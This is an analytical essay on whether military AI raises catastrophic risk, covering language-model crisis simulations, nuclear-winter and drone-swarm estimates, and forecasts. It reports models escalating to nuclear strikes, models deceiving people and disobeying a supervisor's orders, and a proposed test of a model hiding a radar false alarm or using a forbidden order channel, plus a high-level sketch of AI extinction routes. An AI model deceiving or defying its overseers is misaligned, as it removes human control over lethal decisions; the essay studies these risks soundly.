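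CSIS's finding of no difference among 29 players is weak support for its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. If some feature of AI raised the share of players choosing a dangerous option from 30 to 50 per cent, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about four times in five. The rival was also scripted to escalate whatever the players did, so the game couldn't show whether two real governments would have calmed down or provoked each other further.

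If ignorance of a rival's AI does lead to heavier strikes, states might benefit from telling each other something about their systems. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) instead recommends that NATO hide its sensitive AI systems from adversaries and deter them through ambiguity. That would make the systems harder to attack, but it might also leave an adversary as uninformed about its rival's AI as the more aggressive CSIS group was.

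Kunertova's report draws on a workshop that asked experts how NATO should respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. The experts preferred diplomacy and jamming to physical strikes, and considered a nuclear response unacceptable. Kunertova concludes that escalation depends more on the target, the damage and the casualties than on whether the weapons use AI. This is reasonable, though experts at a workshop in Washington may be calmer than people whose city is under attack. Automation can also make the threatened side back down. The British MPs, for example, were less willing to defy a nuclear threat when it was automatic.

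### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces now use AI in war on a scale that no experiment can match. Ukraine's Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva systems combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting software matched, with only 20 people, a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

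These wars are strong evidence that people using AI can kill the wrong people. The strike on the school in Minab is the clearest American example. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, an article mainly about war games played by language models, cites 1,000 reported civilian deaths in Iran in the first few days. That total covers the whole American attack, so it doesn't show how many would have lived if people had chosen the targets without AI.

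Automation bias is only one possible explanation for such deaths. Early reports about Gaza claimed Israeli officers approved targets suggested by the Lavender system within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, an officer could have followed the rules carefully and still approved a strike on an innocent person. Better training against automation bias would do little to prevent deaths caused by a rule that accepts too many errors.

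The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also distinguishes between how these systems affect people's responses to a recommendation and how they increase the number and speed of lawful attacks. Even if every target is lawful and every officer is careful, a commander who receives 100 targets a day instead of ten may fight a much bigger war than the government first intended. This is perhaps the most plausible way AI could have widened these conflicts. To show that it did, researchers would need to know what the commanders would have attacked without it, and governments haven't published that.

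A wrongful strike on civilians differs from escalation between states. It may lead to escalation if the victims' government retaliates more heavily or another country enters the war. But the United States and Israel were already fighting Iran when the school was hit, and Israel's campaign in Gaza was against Hamas. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran were political decisions by leaders. No public investigation has traced a decision to start one of these wars, or to bring another state into it, to faulty AI advice. The closest documented case is still the one in which US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

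### When nobody is on board

Uncrewed weapons can also make it easier to avoid escalation. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said that his forces could also have shot down a nearby American plane carrying about 35 people, but had chosen not to.

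Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a war, and the United States reportedly responded with a cyberattack. But it is hard to imagine him doing so little if Iran had killed 35 Americans. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed and, within a week, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

The United States showed similar restraint in March 2023, when a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. Washington protested and kept flying drones in the region.

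Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in war games with national security professionals. Groups that faced a crisis in which an enemy had shot down a drone escalated less than groups that faced the same crisis with a crewed aircraft. This is stronger evidence than the real cases, because only the type of aircraft differed. The drones in all these cases had human pilots on the ground, so the restraint came from the absence of a crew on board, not from AI.

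The benefit could disappear if drones made clashes more frequent. States send drones to places where they wouldn't risk a pilot, and opponents may be more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. Suppose each loss of a crewed aircraft has a 20 per cent chance of starting a war and each loss of a drone has a 2 per cent chance. If states lose ten drones for every crewed aircraft they would otherwise have lost, the expected number of wars stays the same. A drone that shoots back also causes casualties on the other side, whose government has no reason to respond more mildly because the drone had no crew.

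RAND's researchers concluded from players' behaviour in their game that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may also weaken deterrence. For example, an invader of Estonia could reasonably hope that Britain would only complain about the destruction of a hundred drones, but couldn't expect the same response after killing British soldiers.

### How much the lack of cases proves

Militaries have carried out thousands of AI-assisted strikes without a runaway war, which is decent evidence that AI doesn't make escalation routine. It is much weaker evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers, because no two have fought each other with these systems at scale. Ukraine, Iran and Hamas had no nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan came closest in May 2025, when both used drones heavily, but the fighting lasted only four days and AI played a limited part.

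Three wars are a very small sample, even for judging serious escalation in general. If each were an independent test and AI had caused a serious escalation in none of them, the true rate per war could still be as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Thousands of strikes in one war add less information than the same number of independent tests would, because they share the same opponents and political limits.

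Secrecy weakens the evidence further. A government that escalated because of bad software would rather blame its enemy, and might not know the software was at fault. An analyst's summary can pass through several offices before it reaches a president, and by then nobody may remember that a chatbot helped write it. Petrov's false alarm didn't become public until the 1990s, so a similar case from this year might stay hidden for a decade or more.

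## How language models behave in simulated crises

The evidence on automation so far concerns people who decide how far to trust a machine. Researchers have also run simulated crises in which the decisions are made by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that the Pentagon was already trying out five such models for military planning in 2023.

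### The experiments of 2024

Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days of dealings between eight invented countries, with one model playing all eight. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, including trade talks and a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each choice from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points.

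All the models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated significantly by the end, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. In the games with a peaceful start, only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but with eight countries acting every day this came to an average of 1.2 per game. For GPT-4-Base the share was 7 per cent, or about 20 per game. It once justified a nuclear attack by writing: "We have it! Let's use it." Unlike GPT-4-Base, the other four models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce more of the kind of answers that people rate highly. This training seems to make a big difference to how readily a model escalates.

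*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The researchers told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models did not match the experts better. The simulated teams' choices did not change significantly even when the researchers described every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

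This study's results were mixed, though later writers sometimes cite it as showing that models are simply more aggressive than experts. In the first round, all three models favored an order to hold fire unless fired upon more than the experts did. When the briefing included the president's priorities, which began with protecting American lives and ended with avoiding escalation of the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, possibly because it gave too much weight to the first priority.

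Developers have long since replaced these models, but the worry remains. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, o1 and o3-mini. In its simulations, models deceived people without being told to and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning didn't prevent this.

### Whether better instructions help

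Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think such findings have caused too much alarm. They reran the peaceful-start version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model, and tried two remedies that need no technical skill. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and added a few dozen words to its instructions.

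| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

These effects are large given how little effort they took. The instruction to think about de-escalation also cut nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country per game to zero. But that result comes from only ten games, so it is consistent with nuclear actions occurring in as many as one game in four.

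Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the earlier ones. It doesn't seem to have done so. If the scores are comparable, its starting average of 6.37 was below GPT-4's 9.8 and GPT-3.5's 20.9. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game's scoring also doesn't measure whether a country achieves its aims, so a model that gave way to every invader would get an excellent score. The experiment therefore can't test whether a model would recommend standing firm when it should, as a useful adviser must. It does show that a few words can change a model's advice a great deal, so someone who wanted a war might be able to make that advice more aggressive.

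### Payne's twenty-one games

The fullest recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

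In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). Payne gave the models descriptions of the options but not the numbers. The side that chose the higher option gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

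Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could last up to 40 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 (a nuclear strike on a military target) or higher | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
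| Reached 850 (a threat to destroy cities) or higher | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The wins leave out games in which a model played itself, while the other rows count both sides of those games.

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. It threatened cities in most games but never attacked them. Gemini was erratic. It was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told the enemy was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Payne makes this clear in his main text, but in some footnotes he still describes GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

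No model chose any of the eight concession options, however badly it was losing. Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, though the instructions prompted models to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. The instability view predicts this kind of inadvertent escalation, but the rules made it likely because a model could learn that its opponent's escalation was accidental only if the opponent disclosed it.

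### What the 95 per cent measures

Press reports often give a figure of 95 per cent for these games, sometimes for nuclear threats and sometimes for nuclear strikes. These are easy to confuse because two results in the paper come to 95 per cent, or 20 games out of 21. In 20 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, for instance by announcing that they were considering it. Separately, in 20 games at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

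The second figure, 95 per cent, overstates the number of games with nuclear strikes, because two of the options above 450 are only threats. At 850 a leader targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and at 950 he prepares to launch and gives a last warning. Under the scoring rules, these threats gained less territory if nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon, and Payne writes that threats made before any nuclear use happened three times. If that count is complete, at most three of the 20 games had a threat but no strike. At least 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, therefore included a nuclear strike, though some of those strikes may have been accidents.

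### What the deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. The highest step it reached was typically 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 450 or higher in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand. The change in its win rate is weaker evidence, since chance would produce one that large about 6 per cent of the time.

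However, GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the threat of ruin rather than the deadline. Payne used different stories for games with and without deadlines, and the ones with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the losing leader's government would be destroyed. In another, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. Payne accepts that his design can't fully separate the effect of the threat from that of the deadline.

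The deadlines also differ from the time pressure that worries people who hold the instability view. A president with twelve minutes to decide has less time to think and check, whereas a model could reason at the same length on its last turn as on its first. But the game was about to end, and a nuclear strike on the final turn carries little risk because the opponent never gets to retaliate. Real wars have no preset final turn, so part of what looks like desperation may be a sensible response to an artificial rule.

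### Bad advice or unchosen goals

On the first reading, these studies show that language models could be bad advisers. They can recommend escalation when a calmer choice exists, and their advice can change sharply with the wording of a question. That would support the instability view if leaders listened to them. The danger would be worst if both sides used models whose advice made each side more afraid of the other. Even then, the danger would depend heavily on which models they used. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were used on the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

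On the second reading, the models have dispositions nobody chose, which would support the machine-goals view. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to build a model that is restrained until it faces certain defeat. Payne suspects that RLHF made the model restrained by raising its threshold for escalation, without ruling escalation out, though he can't check this from outside the company. If he is right, tests in calm conditions could badly mislead a government about how a model would behave in a crisis.

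But a disposition that nobody chose isn't necessarily a goal that conflicts with the user's. Payne told the models that defeat would be disastrous, and the rules rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated was mostly doing as it was told. The best candidate in these games for a goal that nobody assigned is GPT-5.2's restraint. The model kept trying to avoid nuclear war while it lost ground, even though it had been told to stand firm, but most people would welcome that deviation. Fujimoto and Benz describe a model that launched strikes despite a supervisor's order not to, which is much closer to what proponents of the machine-goals view fear.

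### What the games reward and leave out

The most serious objection is that the rules of a game can produce the behaviour it seems to discover. Payne's rule for territory is roughly

gain = c × (a − b),

where a is the number of your own action, b the number of your opponent's and c a fixed rate. Whatever the opponent does, a higher a brings more territory. A real leader would subtract the cost of burned cities, which grows enormous towards the top of the ladder, but the territory score contains no such cost. Nuclear use did wear down both sides' forces, and the game also ended if both chose all-out war at once. Still, a player who cared only about winning would have good reason to climb. Nuclear threats also had little chance of deterring such a player, because backing down meant losing ground. Opponents backed down after nuclear use only 14 or 18 per cent of the time, depending on which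 part of the paper one follows.

The briefings also pushed the models toward escalation. According to one, the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. According to another, backing down would lead allies to defect. These briefings make it less surprising that no model conceded anything. However, a briefing in a real crisis might be just as alarming, because frightened officials would write it.

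Payne didn't include experienced people playing the same game, who would be the right comparison for the models. He calls the amount of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but history is a poor comparison for a game with these rules. Experienced people might also use nuclear weapons if the only penalty for losing Berlin, or for using those weapons to win it, were a number on a screen.

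Models may also treat a crisis as fiction. Their training data includes many thrillers and Cold War strategy books, in which crises tend to get worse. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by not mentioning a simulation and telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. But the countries were named after colours, which could easily have revealed that the scenario was invented. If a model treats the scenario as unreal, the results could be biased in either direction. It may escalate for dramatic effect, as in a story, or behave better than it would in a real crisis because the scenario looks like a safety test.

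With only 21 games and seven stories, each pair of models met at most a few times in any one situation. Researchers could fix the small sample by paying to run thousands more games, but that wouldn't make the rules realistic, and they would have to repeat the games for each new model. Newer studies have begun to vary the conditions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's game to realistic regions, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models with governments in real territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and examines whether another language could make models more restrained.

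No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and Payne says nobody proposes it, which is a good reason not to treat his results as a forecast of nuclear war. The results are still relevant because a model can influence a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting the options. Elbaum and Panter report that companies are already developing such tools for senior officials.

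### An experiment that would separate the two readings

A better test would make the model an adviser to Belmar's president, with access to the warning data and to a channel for sending orders, which it has been told not to use. A simple program with fixed rules could play the president, so that the games were comparable. In half the games the president would say she preferred losing a border province to using nuclear weapons, and in the other half she would want the province held even if that meant using them. Half the games in each group would have a deadline but the same stakes as the rest, and play would continue after the deadline so that a late strike could bring retaliation.

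In every game, the president would reject the model's first recommendation. Satellites would then signal an attack, but a radar reading would show that it was a false alarm. The researchers would record whether she received the reading.

A bad adviser might misread the radar or recommend a strike too readily. But its advice should change with what the president wants, and it should report the radar reading even when the reading undercuts its recommendation. It should also make fewer mistakes when its instructions are clearer. A system with a goal of its own would push for the same outcome under both sets of orders and look for another way to get it if the president refused. It might leave out the reading, exaggerate its confidence in the satellites or use the forbidden channel. Its goal could also be to prevent a strike, as it would be if a model invented a radar fault to stop one the president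 had lawfully ordered.

Researchers would need about 200 games in each of the four conditions, or 800 per model, to distinguish a model that withholds the reading in 10 per cent of games from one that withholds it in 20 per cent. If the games were as long as Payne's, they would produce about 30 million words of reasoning per model. Nobody could read it all, but a program could easily check whether the model had passed on the reading. A few dozen teams of human advisers should play the same role, because people also leave inconvenient facts out of briefings.

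The model might still detect that the crisis was invented. Researchers could hide the radar reading among hundreds of routine messages and check whether the model withheld it more often when its reasoning mentioned a test. If it withheld the reading only when its reasoning treated the crisis as fiction, that would be weak evidence of a dangerous goal. If it withheld the reading just as often when its reasoning treated the missiles as real, and did so under both sets of orders, bad advice would no longer be a good explanation.

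## How large and how likely each catastrophe is

An experiment can measure how often a language model hides a warning, but not how often that would lead to war or how many people the war would kill. To estimate these, researchers rely on climate models, cost estimates and forecasters' judgement. The answers also depend heavily on two choices made before any calculation.

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on the threshold for a catastrophe and on whether they count a whole risk or only the part that AI adds. A war that kills 20 million people is a catastrophe if the threshold is 10 million deaths, but not if it is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people long before modern AI, so attributing the entire risk of nuclear war to military AI would greatly overstate AI's effect.

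### Deaths from the bombs and from hunger

A war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons would kill more than 21 million people directly, according to a 2007 estimate by Toon and colleagues cited in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). Famine could kill many more. Soot from burning cities could dim sunlight around the world for years if it reached the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out of the air.

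In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modeled how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show the range.

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
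| The United States, its allies, Russia and China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. In another of the scenarios, with 47 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion people would starve without trade, but the same harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the livestock grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. Frightened governments are unlikely to share that much, but the famine estimate still depends partly on predicting what they would do.

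Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, put famine deaths in the largest case at about 6 billion, assuming that those who get food receive enough to stay active. They think current models probably underestimate the harm, because the models leave out radioactive fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and seeds. Damage to the ozone layer would kill far fewer people. The 2026 paper on ultraviolet radiation puts the extra deaths at more than 75,000 in some cases.

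Scientists mainly disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated fires in an area modelled on suburban Atlanta and found that too little soot rose high enough to cool the world much. Robock and others replied that a suburb has much less to burn than a dense Asian city. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists mostly expect severe cooling while weapons laboratories mostly doubt it, and connects this split with the laboratories' interest in keeping a first strike credible. That interest is a reason to check the laboratories' work, but it doesn't prove that their fire model is wrong.

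The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, left the matter unsettled. It found large uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the harvest, and these accumulate. According to the review, countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them, and its large-war scenario has 2,000 warheads.

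As a rough estimate, if soot rises in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads would put about 68 million tonnes into the stratosphere instead of 150 million. If only a fifth of that amount reached the stratosphere, the total would be about 14 million tonnes, close to a scenario in which Xia and colleagues expect 926 million people to go without food. A twentieth would be below their smallest case. A UN panel is due to report on these questions in 2027.

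Direct deaths alone would take any of these wars past 10 million. The largest war in the table would directly kill 360 million people, less than 5% of humanity, so it would reach the 10% threshold only if hundreds of millions more starved.

### What a drone swarm would cost

Autonomous weapons could in theory kill on this scale without nuclear weapons. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, discuss a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Suppose a small armed drone costs $100 and half of all drones kill one person each. Killing 100,000 people then takes 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to $40 million to cover delivery.

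An American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million and could probably kill more people than a swarm if it hit a big city. Maas and colleagues therefore think swarms may be less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically. But swarms don't require uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely.

By Aguirre's figures, killing a million people would take 2 million drones and cost $400 million. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could get enough drones in the next decade or so. They cited a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over ten years.

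The war in Ukraine has overtaken that estimate. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) reports that independent analysts think Ukraine built about 4 million drones in 2025, while Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia builds 1.2 to 1.8 million a year. It also gives a forecast of 5 or 6 million for Ukraine in 2026. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, gives a figure of 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone, which are small craft that a pilot steers through a camera.

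Some of the gap probably comes from confusing what factories could build with what the government can afford, but the growth seems real. The defence ministry says it received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The comparison with the 2019 estimate is a little unfair, because that estimate mostly concerned bigger and more expensive aircraft. But one country at war now builds at least twice as many drones in a year as Aguirre calculated it would take to kill a million people. Maas and colleagues did acknowledge that states facing a major enemy might expand production quickly.

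His assumption that half the drones succeed looks much weaker. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* reports a Ukrainian minister's claim that drones had hit more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2026 and helped to kill or badly wound about 167,000 soldiers, but warns that this is hard to verify. If Ukraine used 2 million drones, each casualty took about 12. Many of those soldiers survived, so a million deaths would take at least 12 million drones at that rate. Civilians would be easier to hit than soldiers protected by nets and jammers, so an attack on a city might need far fewer drones.

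Delivery is probably the biggest obstacle. Most FPV drones fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, and most still need a pilot. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries and drove them close to Russian bomber bases, after spending about a year and a half preparing the operation. Two million drones would be about 17,000 times as many. An army could launch them from its own front line instead, but the deaths would be concentrated in one region, and Maas and colleagues count a disaster as a global catastrophe only if it affects several regions. Their conclusion that swarms alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe still seems right, even though limits on production are no longer a good reason for it.

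### Whether AI could kill everyone

Human extinction is much harder to cause than a lesser catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes a 2025 study in which he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how an AI system could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try to. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it.

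They examined nuclear weapons first. They think some people would survive the explosions, fallout and cold even if an AI system fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The warheads couldn't irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Vermeer's team found disease more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI system would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

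The team's other plausible route was to heat the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases that trap far more heat could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the world's annual plastic production. The factories making the gases would have to escape international monitoring.

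To carry out any of these plans, the system would need to have extinction as its goal and control the necessary equipment. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and couldn't happen by accident, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it.

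*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, replies that an AI system wouldn't need a single decisive attack. Once people had permanently lost control of it, it could take as long as it needed, and could even order some people to kill others. This is a fair objection to treating isolated survivors as a serious barrier to extinction. But it makes losing control the hard step, and RAND's study wasn't designed to estimate how likely that is.

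Neither of the two plausible routes to extinction requires an army's missiles. Access to nuclear weapons could let a misaligned system kill hundreds of millions of people, but on RAND's analysis it wouldn't be enough to cause human extinction. Armed forces may therefore add less to the risk of extinction than to the risk of a smaller catastrophe.

### What forecasters think

The most useful probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In 2024 it published a study of nuclear risk with 110 nuclear experts and 41 experienced forecasters. The figures below are medians, and the experts in each row specialise in that row's risk.

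| Question | Experts | Superforecasters or experienced forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 (2024 study) | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 (2022) | 8% | 4% |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 (2022) | 12% | 2.1% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 (2022) | 0.55% | 0.07% |
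| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 (2022) | 3% | 0.38% |

The philosopher Toby Ord's much-quoted estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. His figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because an existential catastrophe includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one such outcome, in which people survive and may even prosper but can never regain influence over their own future.

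A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 also combined the two outcomes, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Many of those researchers have no special knowledge of war or disease, so the survey is better evidence of widespread worry in the field than of the actual risk.

Discussion doesn't seem to bring people's estimates of the risk much closer. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried experts spend weeks examining each other's arguments about AI. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

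### How much military AI adds

If the chance of a nuclear war killing more than 10 million people by 2045 were 5 per cent without military AI, and military AI raised it by a fifth, AI would add one percentage point. The fifth is invented, since nobody has measured the effect. The 5 per cent is the nuclear experts' median estimate, which presumably already included whatever effect they expected AI to have. If they expected AI to raise the risk by a fifth, AI would account for about 0.8 of the 5 percentage points. If the sceptics are right that better warning makes war less likely, military AI could lower the risk.

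No published forecast for misaligned AI uses the same threshold and date. The closest figures come from the 2022 tournament, which also asked how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 0.73 per cent and the AI experts' was 5 per cent. These estimates cover five more years, which makes them slightly too high, but their threshold is about 80 times as many deaths, which makes them too low, perhaps by a lot. They also include deliberate misuse of AI as well as misalignment.

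Among both experts and superforecasters, the estimate for AI is several times larger than the addition to nuclear risk. The ranking appears to depend on whom one believes only when the nuclear experts' figure for that addition, one percentage point, is compared with the superforecasters' estimate for AI. Superforecasters give lower estimates for almost everything. The experienced forecasters in the nuclear study put the risk of war at 1 per cent, and a fifth of that is 0.2 points. For the two risks to be equal, military AI would have to double or nearly double the chance of nuclear war.

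This comparison still isn't fair, because it counts only the nuclear risk that military AI adds but all the risk from misaligned AI, whether military or civilian. A civilian company might build the misaligned system, which might do as much harm even if no army had ever bought such a system. Suppose armed forces account for a tenth of the risk from misaligned AI, which is again an invented figure.

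| Threshold | Group | Added through nuclear war | All AI risk | A tenth of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths by 2045 (for AI, a tenth of humanity by 2050) | Experts | 1.0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| | Superforecasters | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| A tenth of humanity by 2100 | Experts | 1.6 | 12 | 1.2 |
| | Superforecasters | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | Experts | 0.11 | 3 | 0.3 |
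| | Superforecasters | 0.015 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

All figures are in percentage points. If the military share is set at a tenth, strategic instability is the larger danger at the first two thresholds, and misaligned AI is the larger danger for extinction. Both groups of forecasters give this ranking, though their probabilities differ widely.

The ranking for extinction would change back if armed forces accounted for less than about 4 per cent of the risk from misaligned AI. RAND's study makes so small a share more plausible, since its plausible routes to extinction didn't require an army's weapons. But an arms race might push every developer to hurry, and armed forces would then be responsible for much more than a tenth of the risk. Nobody seems to have estimated this share, although the overall answer depends on it about as much as on the probabilities people usually debate.

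The comparison also depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. Raising the probability of a war that kills 360 million people by one percentage point adds 3.6 million expected deaths. If another 5.3 billion people starve, it adds about 57 million. So someone who compares the dangers by expected deaths could change the nuclear estimate nearly sixteenfold by revising their assumptions about soot and food trade, without learning anything new about AI.

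### Why the numbers are weak and people use them anyway

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, when only one country had the bomb. Eighty-one years without one is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with any annual risk up to about 3.6 per cent. At that upper limit, the odds of a nuclear war in the 19 years to 2045 would be roughly even. The historical record therefore rules out very little, and any estimate below that limit depends on judgement.

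Those judgements vary widely. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on whether people could eat tree leaves if sunlight dimmed, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of such a war by 2045 is 17 per cent, more than three times the nuclear experts' median estimate, which also covers much smaller wars.

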